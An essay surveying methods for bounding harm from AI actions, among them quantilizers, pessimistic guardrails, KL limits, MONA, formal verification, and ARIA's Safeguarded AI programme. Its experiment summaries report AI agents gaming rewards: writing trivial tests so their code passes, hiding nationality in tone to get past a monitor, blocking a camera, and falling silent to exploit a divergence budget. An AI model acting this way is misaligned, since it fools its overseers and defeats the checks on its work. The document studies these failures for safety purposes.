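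Repeated decisions cause a separate problem. Two decisions with *q* = 1/8 each can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as under the base distribution, while quantilizing the pair as one choice would limit the factor to 8. If harms add up over the decisions, the original bound still holds for the total, but it fails when the harm comes from the combination of actions. For example, an assistant that adds one line a day to a program, with *q* = 1/2, could make a particular thirty-line virus a billion times as likely, although no single line became more than twice as likely. Quantilizing the whole month's work at once would avoid this, but the system would then have to plan a month ahead, which a short horizon was supposed to prevent.

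Ranking every possible plan is impossible in practice, so a contributor to the forum thread *explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing *N* actions from a model and taking the best, or choosing at random among the top few. This method, best-of-*N*, has a similar bound. The chosen action can't cost more than all *N* candidates together, so its expected cost is at most *N* times that of a single action drawn from the model.

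*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the method on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke safety rules in 10.3% of runs. With 75 candidates and a base rate that high, the bound is far above 1, so safety depends on the scores. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured those with over-optimistic scores, an instance of model exploitation. Weaker selection, which spread the choice over several high-scoring candidates, still raised safe completion by 8 to 9 points over no selection, but spreading the choice too evenly lost most of the gain. The experimenters had to find the right strength by trying several.

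### A harm bound from the most cautious plausible theory

The quantilizer needs no estimate of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead try to estimate the probability that each action will cause harm, without knowing which theory of the world is correct. They consider a set of theories that includes the true one. Averaging the theories' estimates could hide a high estimate from the true theory, but the highest estimate in the set is never below the true probability. A large enough set will always include a theory that predicts disaster, so the method has to exclude implausible theories without excluding the true one.

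The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable given the data. It keeps each theory whose posterior probability is at least *α* times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and an action has a 0.1%, 2% and 60% chance of causing harm under them, respectively. The average harm probability, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.9%. With *α* = 0.05, the guardrail drops the last theory and uses 2%. With *α* = 0.005, it keeps all three and uses 60%.

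Bengio and colleagues proved that if *α* is smaller than *δ* times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the guardrail never underestimates the harm of any action at any time. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability is not expected to increase with new observations. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/*δ* is therefore at most *δ*. This means the true theory's posterior probably never falls below *δ* times its prior, which is enough to keep it on the list. The data don't have to be independent, so the agent may influence what it observes. With independent data, a simpler rule that uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm works after enough observations, though the proof gives no number.

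The main assumption is that the true theory has a nonzero prior, but the size of that prior also matters. If it is one in a billion and *δ* is 0.05, *α* has to be below one in 20 billion, and the guardrail has to account for theories with almost no support. A stronger world model affects the bound in two ways. More data eliminate false theories, but a model that can express more theories usually gives each a smaller prior.

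The group tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determine the average payoff of each arm, and the agent tends to choose arms with high expected payoffs. The game lasts up to 25 turns, but a payoff above a threshold makes the machine explode and ends the game, so seeking high payoffs conflicts with safety.

Over 10,000 games, the guardrail blocked almost everything when *α* was very small, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *α* near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averages over all the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes the reverse. The extra caution had no clear advantage at values where the agent could still do something useful.

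The 1,024 possible settings had equal priors, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee only when *α* is below about 0.001. At larger values, the guardrail still overestimated harm much more often than the theorem required, but this was due to the less dangerous actions, where a guardrail matters least. For actions with a true 50% chance of explosion, a large *α* usually led to an underestimate.

Small risks can add up over many actions, as with Scientist AI's guardrail. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion over 25 turns is 93%. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when its harm threshold was 10%.

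A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts *recorded* harm agree as long as the records are correct, so no amount of data can distinguish them. With a small enough *α*, both probably stay on the list of theories, so the guardrail can block a first attempt to tamper with the records. The guardrail loses this protection once the records have failed.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to find the cautious theory efficiently and how to stop an agent from searching for loopholes in a learned risk estimator. The later guardrail for Scientist AI uses the averaged posterior, and Bengio and colleagues want designers to set its threshold conservatively to allow for estimation errors.

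### Guardrails for language-model agents

The list of plausible theories cannot yet be computed for a large neural network, so experiments with real agents use a language model as a rough world model instead. *SafePred* (2026) found that a guardrail of this kind made computer-using agents safer, but the guardrail's failures showed that it depended on the model's reasoning and on the quality of the written safety policy.

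Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They tested four language models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks under three conditions. In the first, the agent acted without predictions. In the second, it could read predictions of what its action would cause. In the third, the guardrail could veto the action and send it back for revision. The table compares the first and third conditions.

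| Model | Workflow safety score | Workflow completion score | Household tasks with confirmed safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The veto made all four models safer in the workflows, but only Gemini had more confirmed safe successes in the household tasks. With the veto, the models also processed 6.3 times as much text in the workflows and 3.2 times as much in the household tasks. When the predictions were only advice, two of the four models became less safe in the workflows.

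The predictions became much less reliable several steps ahead. Because most actions were harmless, the world model could also have high overall accuracy and still miss dangerous ones. Some of the safety gain remained even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, so perhaps part of the benefit comes from making an agent stop and reconsider, whatever the world model predicted. When they used predictions checked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, agents still broke safety rules later in the same runs. This is direct evidence of the gap in claim 2, since a correct verdict on one action didn't make the whole sequence safe.

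### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models commonly use another limit, a penalty that keeps the agent close to the base model it was trained from. The base model learns to predict human text, and reinforcement learning then turns it into an agent by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a reward. Developers usually measure the distance between the two by the KL divergence, in nats. This is the average of ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*)) over the agent's own actions, where π(*a*) is the probability the agent gives to action *a* and β(*a*) is the probability the base model gives it.

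A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from its base distribution. A policy that meets the same KL limit may still break the quantilizer's bound, because the quantilizer limits the probability ratio for every action, while a KL limit applies only to the average log ratio. Such a policy could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe to about 38%, while the quantilizer could raise it to at most 0.01%.

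A KL penalty can be looser still. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the optimal policy under such a penalty multiplies each base probability by an exponential function of the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the penalty has a weight of 1 and a flawed reward function gives the catastrophe 15 points more than everything else, the catastrophe's probability rises from one in a million to about 77%.

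These figures assume that the base model is trustworthy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a base model that only imitates a trustworthy person. Training pushes the imitator to give some probability to everything the person does, but pushes much less against giving a little probability to things the person never does. Suppose the person never deletes backups, but the imitator gives this a 0.1% chance. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

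Cohen and colleagues argue that the stray probabilities are not tiny and scattered but largest where they are most dangerous. Their ideal imitator is Bayesian. It considers every computer program as a possible description of the person and gives shorter programs more weight, with each additional bit of length halving the weight.

For any program that describes the person well, there is another that behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs and then pursues the highest possible reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second program's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first. Because the two programs make the same predictions until the event, earlier data cannot change their relative weight. When the event happens, the imitator must therefore give reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least roughly 2^−Δ. The agent can wait for the event and then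 switch to the reward-seeking program, which adds about Δ bits of divergence once. It can then continue for as long as it likes with almost no further divergence.

Δ is small if the goal and the triggering event are both simple to describe. "Maximize the sum of the rewards" is a simple goal, even if achieving it takes great skill. Even a switch that needs 1,000 bits (693 nats) can fit within a generous allowance. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token (a word or part of a word) would accumulate that much unused allowance after about 70,000 tokens.

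More training data hardly helps, because it can only make the simplest event yet to occur harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A stronger predictor, in the sense of a better Bayesian imitator, therefore doesn't restore the limit. Replacing KL with total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because only reward-maximizing actions would gain probability under that limit, even if the base policy copied the person perfectly.

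The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that no computer can carry out. Its safety implications also depend on near-maximal reward being dangerous. The theorem is still relevant despite these limits, but real networks may not assign probability to the same alternatives.

### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of the language model Mixtral. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and plain Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned a reward when an automatic classifier judged the student's reply positive in tone. Each episode ended at 256 tokens, and the agent could depart from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats per episode. They fixed a total limit because ordinary penalties had failed. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so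 strong that the agent learned nothing.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, so mutual silence earned steady rewards. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. In longer episodes with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the budget per token was smaller.

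GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred plain Mixtral's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a shy student, and conclude that the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. That seems likely, but they didn't measure it, and web text probably contains many broken transcripts. The experiment showed that a small budget can be enough to move an agent from a good predictor to a simple, unhelpful behaviour, though silence is far from catastrophic. It didn't test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem requires.

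### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy selects plausible theories by the same rule as the harm bound, but these theories are about how the person acts. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible theory assigns to it. If one theory gives "left" 70% and "right" 30%, and another gives each 50%, the imitator goes left with 50% probability and right with 30%. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks the person what to do.

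If the true theory of the person is on the list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent within *b* nats of the imitator is then also within *b* nats of the person, and it has zero probability of doing anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

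Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed this imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) and proved that its total divergence from the person over *t* steps grows no faster than *t*^(2/3), so the average per step shrinks towards zero. Requests for help also become rarer, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but there can still be many of them. If the probability at step *t* were *t*^−0.4, the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in the first million steps.

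No practical version of the remedy exists. Several separately trained networks might approximate the list of theories, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the networks could miss the same theory. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a simpler form of pessimism to best-of-*N* selection by lowering the scores of responses the scoring model is uncertain about. The guarantee for the imitator doesn't apply to this method. Even if the remedy worked perfectly, it would also reduce performance, because an agent that stays close to a person gives up strategies that no person would consider.

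### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Another approach restricts what the agent learns to plan for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so the agent can learn a multi-step trick that nobody understands. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes that credit. It rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

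Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence its present approval, for example by misleading the overseer. They then compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its code scored well on those tests but badly on a separate set of good ones. The MONA agent earned less reward during training but wrote better code.

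In another test, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always determined the right answer, while the applicant's finances matched that answer only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same income and expenses favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor didn't flag this. MONA's decisions didn't depend on nationality. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, the ordinary agent still disguised the information, probably because the original model already tended not to mention nationality.

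The last environment was a grid on which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, while a fully short-sighted one pushed in only one.

The protection depends on where the foresight comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the score that a frozen model obtained when it completed the task. Hacking returned because the agent learned to use its own tone to signal nationality to the frozen model. This is a serious problem for designs with a strong world model, where simulating the outcome would be the natural way to estimate an action's future value. If the simulation were perfect and included the agent's own later actions, the incentives would be much like those of ordinary training. Consulting a better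 forecaster, such as a prediction market, carries a related risk. Traders might notice the hidden nationality signal and correctly forecast a high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve the trick.

MONA doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as writing code that just returns the expected test answers, and it doesn't remove long-range behaviour that a model has picked up elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues point out that training a model to predict one word at a time already produces coherent paragraphs, and that a model could pursue a multi-step trick that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. So when the underlying predictor is strong, a short horizon in training is weaker evidence that the model will have a short horizon in use.

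An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

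*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher, suggests that good approval may also be hard to learn. It starts from the original project's published data for neural-network agents in the box-pushing game. Ordinary agents hacked in 91.5% of games, while MONA agents with perfect approval never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from a trained classifier. The best such agent didn't hack either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games and mostly failed at the task. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agents may have had too little practice to learn either the task or the hack.

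## Proofs about actions relative to a formal world model

Guaranteed Safe AI lets an AI search for actions by any method and with any amount of computing power, but allows an action only if a verifier can show that its effects in a mathematical world model meet a safety specification. This is the only restriction on the decision policy, and unlike the bounds on quantilizers and imitators, it doesn't involve comparing the agent with a baseline. It addresses claim 2, that limits on action choice bound the whole system, more directly than the other limits do, because a proof can cover a long sequence of actions and all their consequences in the model. But safety then depends on the model being right wherever a proof relies on it.

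### A valid proof about an unsafe plant

Suppose an AI controls the pumps at a water-treatment plant. According to the world model, a tank has a 0.001 chance of overflowing in any hour under the AI's proposed schedule, independently of the other hours. The safety specification allows a chance of at most 0.01 per eight-hour shift. The verifier computes

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁸ ≈ 0.008,

and the schedule passes.

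Suppose a worn valve has raised the true risk to 0.002 an hour. The risk for the shift is then 1 − 0.998⁸ ≈ 0.016, so the plant is unsafe by its own standard. The proof is still valid, because it established only that the schedule meets the specification in the model. Checking the proof again would therefore not reveal the fault, and someone has to inspect the valve or data that the valve affects.

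Besides the verifier's guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues require the specification to express society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation. The model must cover all future effects of the AI and its environment that matter to the specification, and should overestimate the possibilities where feasible. The worn valve violates this condition on the model, and a proof inside the model can't establish that the condition holds.

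An appendix to their paper states the definition more formally. A policy *π* chooses actions based on past observations and actions. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification *ψ* assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of policy and model, and the verifier computes or estimates *ψ*(*π*, *m*). The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. For the tank, *ψ* could be the probability that a shift passes without an overflow, with a permitted range of 0.99 to 1.

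### Levels of world model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so entries in the same row of the table aren't equivalent.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
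| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties | Test templates with randomized details |
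| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Logical formulas in which neural networks recognize some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, also using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Probabilistic inference that would eventually cover every input |
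| 7 | – | A complete statement of everything people want | Eventual coverage, starting with the most suspicious cases |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The tank calculation is at level 9. Most current safety testing is in the lower half of the scale. It can find failures but can't rule them out.

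One system can mix levels of world model, since engineers may have an excellent model of a sensor and only a rough one of the people around it. A learned distribution over causal theories, as in Scientist AI, would be at about level 2. Level 4 is much more ambitious because it requires a proof that connects each simplification to fundamental physics, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to take an immense amount of computation.

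Human behaviour is hard to model, but the verifier doesn't always have to predict it. The model can list the actions a person might take, and the proof then has to cover all of them. If a plant operator may open or close a valve at any time, the schedule has to be safe whenever they do either. This keeps the model simple, but if the list also includes opening the floodgates, it may be impossible to prove any schedule safe.

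The specification normally has to refer to outcomes, as in "never flood the street", which is why it needs a world model. A program can check a rule about outputs, such as "never output more than 50% pump power", without a model of the water. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that an AI can satisfy the specification completely, so that beyond some point further optimization gains nothing. For the tank, a schedule with a 0.992 chance of no overflow passes just as well as one with a 0.9999 chance. As with the thresholds in Arbital's entry on mild optimization, a plan that includes building a second, unrestrained AI could also pass, unless the world model represents what that AI would do.

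Defining harm is harder than setting a threshold. Learning a definition from people's behaviour or feedback doesn't fully solve the problem, because different reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well. Once an AI optimizes against a measurable substitute for harm, the substitute can fail as the thermostat's hallway sensor did. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that specifications for whole systems can be easier to write than specifications for their parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

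### How an untrusted AI submits an action

The people running a plant don't have to trust the AI that proposes its schedule, because a small program can check a certificate that the schedule meets a specification in a world model, however long the certificate took to find. They first agree on the world model and the specification, possibly with help from other AI systems, and experts audit both. The AI then submits its schedule with a certificate. If the certificate passes, the schedule runs. Otherwise, the checker can return a counterexample, and the AI can try again.

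For an example of a certificate, suppose the tank has 100 marks on its wall and overflows at mark 100. The shift starts at mark 95. In the model, the proposed schedule makes the water rise by one mark in an hour with probability 0.2 and fall by one mark with probability 0.8. The AI submits the function

*B*(*x*) = 4^−(100 − *x*),

where *x* is the current mark. *B* equals 1 at the overflow and is four times smaller for each mark below it. The checker has to confirm that *B* doesn't rise on average from one hour to the next. One mark up it is 4*B*, and one mark down it is *B*/4, so its average next value is

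0.2 × 4*B* + 0.8 × *B*/4 = *B*.

By a standard theorem, if a quantity is never negative and doesn't rise on average, its chance of ever reaching 1 is at most its starting value. Here the starting value is 4⁻⁵, or about 0.001, so the schedule passes. The checker didn't have to simulate any shifts, and the proof is valid whether the AI found *B* by insight or by trial and error.

Mathematicians call this kind of function a supermartingale. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the founding plan of a UK research programme, Dalrymple hoped to unite supermartingales and several other kinds of certificate in one proof language. Nobody could write such a function by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes training another neural network to serve as the function. The checker then has to confirm the inequality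 for that network, which takes more work than the sum above but less than the search.

A dishonest AI gains nothing by submitting a false certificate, but it could look for actions that are safe in the model and harmful in the world, and submit true certificates for those. An honest AI that searches for cheap pumping can also exploit the model's errors, so proof checking doesn't remove the need for claim 3.

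### Doubt about the model

The formal definition allows for uncertainty by letting the world model return a set of probability distributions. Suppose the engineers know only that the hourly overflow risk is between 0.0005 and 0.002. The verifier uses the worst case, calculates an overflow risk of 0.016 for the shift and rejects the schedule. The schedule would pass only if the upper end of the range were below about 0.00126. If the engineers had only the plant's own record, they would need about 2,400 hours without an overflow, under unchanged conditions, to be 95% confident that the hourly risk was below that limit. Greater uncertainty therefore leads to more refusals, as it does with the guardrail that uses the most cautious plausible theory.

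Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple lower bound on the probability of safety when the model may be wrong altogether. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each of *n* steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and *ε* = 0.001, this bound is 0.992 for an eight-hour shift but only 0.0002 for a year of continuous operation. This supports their recommendation of short deployments, each followed by a new verification. But repeated verification reduces the total risk only if it uses new information about the plant, and *ε* must come from evidence outside the proof.

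Run-time checks supply some of that information by monitoring the assumptions behind the proof. If the model assumes that no more than 40 litres of water flow in per second, a reading of 45 shows immediately that the proof no longer applies. Counting overflows is a poor check by comparison, because a tank with a true risk of 0.002 an hour overflows only once in 500 hours on average, and by then the harm has happened.

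A fallback controller can then take over. It should be simpler, and its proof should rest on weaker assumptions, for example that inflow never exceeds 80 litres per second. Suppose it needs two minutes to open a relief channel, while the pumps remove 40 litres per second. In the worst case the tank gains a net 40 litres per second for 120 seconds, or 4,800 litres, so the main controller must always leave at least that much room. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching the AI off may not be safe, for example when it is driving a car.

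A fallback can also make the proofs smaller. The verifier can prove that the fallback could still prevent an overflow after the next action, instead of proving that everything a complicated policy might do later is safe. All this works only for errors that the sensors reveal in time. If the worn valve doesn't change any reading before the tank overflows, the monitor won't detect it.

### Can the model be accurate enough?

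Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the world, over short periods. For example, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to fail. The proofs did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. By those figures, eliminating every software fault would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

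Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework moves the safety problem into the world model, and that someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. Second, they argue that an AI must carry out complicated plans reliably to threaten humanity, and that if AI systems can do this, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

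The second reply is the weakest. An attacker doesn't need a complete model of the world, only one plan that works, and can correct that plan along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every way the plan could cause harm. The third reply is better, because inspectors can dispute an explicit assumption such as the 40-litre limit, and sensors can monitor it. But making this reply means conceding much of what Hatfield-Dodds says. Ammann also accepts, in a 2026 plan, that as proof search grows, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people must then audit carefully.

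Part of the disagreement concerns the word "guarantee". Dickson says advocates hope to prove failure rates of zero, and objects much less to using models for rough estimates. Under the looser definition in the 2024 paper, a guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm, or even an estimate that would converge on such a bound with unlimited computing. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their aim to the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for quantitative models but a weaker one for formal proof, since the bridge builders relied mainly on estimates and safety margins.

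### DNA, misinformation and the limits of specifications

The sharpest dispute is about DNA synthesis. One of the paper's examples is an AI that verifies that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a conservative bound. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus will do would require simulating the virus and the human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Measurement is also a problem. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

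A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that Dickson attacks an impossible version of the proposal, because Dalrymple and colleagues also mention the narrower aim of a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That aim looks feasible. A program can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and engineers can prove that the machine never prints a match. But a new virus that isn't on the list would pass. Only the broad specification would protect against an AI that designs new pathogens, and Dickson's objection to it stands.

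Dickson's other main example is a guarantee that a chatbot will not misinform anyone. The developer can't know where an answer will end up, and even an authentic photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge nearly the same difficulty in ruling out harmful advice, which would require a very detailed world model and a definition of harm that people dispute in borderline cases. They answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal objective, and that better AI will help people write and criticize specifications. For now, they recommend narrow uses with narrow specifications, which is sensible but leaves general-purpose assistants largely outside the guarantee.

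### Proofs for very large systems

Even a small language model has billions of parameters, which Hatfield-Dodds considers far too many for existing verification tools. Treating the parameters as exact real numbers would make the proofs easier but irrelevant, because computers round numbers and rounding errors cause failures.

This objection is strong against proofs about a network's behaviour on every possible input, but weaker against proofs about one proposed schedule, which a verifier can check without examining the network. Dalrymple and colleagues give another reason to work on the world model instead of the network. The rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, and in other domains too an understandable world model may be easier to build than an understandable policy.

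In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that uses the same algorithm. Researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition also has an exact specification, unlike "don't harm anyone".

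The labour of finding proofs used to be another obstacle. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to Ammann's 2026 letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI has quickly reduced this labour. The letter cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications on which ordinary models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026, researchers used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in the proof language Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original.

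Dickson had expected AI to help with theorem proving but doubted that it would help as much with modelling and measurement, at least before superintelligence. The software results don't contradict this, because the zlib theorem doesn't require a model of anything outside the program.

Two further objections concern use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden parts or manufacturing defects, or that an online chatbot is the one its developer verified. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that reveals tampering, but in 2026 Ammann still listed the link between a proof and the actual system as an open problem. Hatfield-Dodds argues that building verified tools instead of general AI wouldn't last, because users can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop. This objection concerns claim 4, that the separation lasts in use,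 and a proof about the tool's code doesn't answer it.

### The original Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test many of these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published the founding plan in February 2024. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and allow it to operate only within agreed limits. Advanced AI would help write the world model, search for proofs and train a controller that other programs could verify. A backup policy with stronger guarantees would take over when verification failed.

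Dalrymple divided the work into three tracks, each meant to refute a common objection. The first track would build languages and software for world models, specifications and certificates, to answer people who thought nobody could specify real-world safety formally. The machine-learning track would train a controller for an important complex system, in simulation, and show that it had verified safety bounds and still outperformed controllers without them. The applications track would lead to an organization using such a system, for example to balance an electricity grid, manage a supply chain or optimize clinical trials.

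The plan favoured applications where scientists already understood the system, could measure it well and could predict its behaviour without knowing its starting conditions extremely precisely. Dickson's objections are weakest in these cases. Success would have shown that the method works for a power grid, without showing that it works for a new virus or a persuasive chatbot.

The plan also had a political aim. Dalrymple reasoned that rival powers would have good reason to agree to wait if powerful AI with quantitative guarantees could make the world safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, produce more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. The demonstrations were meant to persuade them that this was possible.

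In April 2025, nine research teams across the UK were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). For the machine-learning track, ARIA planned to award £18 million to one non-profit organization and funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

### Why the programme changed

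ARIA stopped the machine-learning track shortly before applications for that award closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Many of the skills the track was meant to develop would probably soon appear in ordinary models, so a dedicated team had become much less valuable. Dalrymple had told a colleague that the competition would more likely than not end without a winner, and the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

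ARIA then changed the applications track, dropping a planned second round of funding for physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. Existing projects continued to their scheduled end. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the track was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. This plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that the assumption had proved false. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director.

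Ammann's plan of May 2026 gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The change is not evidence that verified controllers are impossible. Neither reason was a failed test of the gatekeeper, and ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track before making the main award, so the attempt to train a verified controller on that scale never began. The change does count somewhat against claim 4, because developers released general-purpose systems without waiting for a gatekeeper.

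### The turn to cybersecurity

In the new plan, AI systems still submit work with certificates, but the work is mainly software, and the specification mainly concerns attacks on that software. The world model can be much smaller because it often has to describe little more than what an attacker can do and how the hardware behaves. Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier American military programme. Expert attackers could not break the verified flight-control software it produced, including software for a manned helicopter.

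Dalrymple's favoured first project was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. ARIA also argues that a proof checker is harder for an AI to fool than a set of tests, because the code must be correct in every case. This holds only if someone else controls the specification, because an AI that writes its own could choose a trivial one, as the coding agent in the MONA experiments wrote trivial tests for itself.

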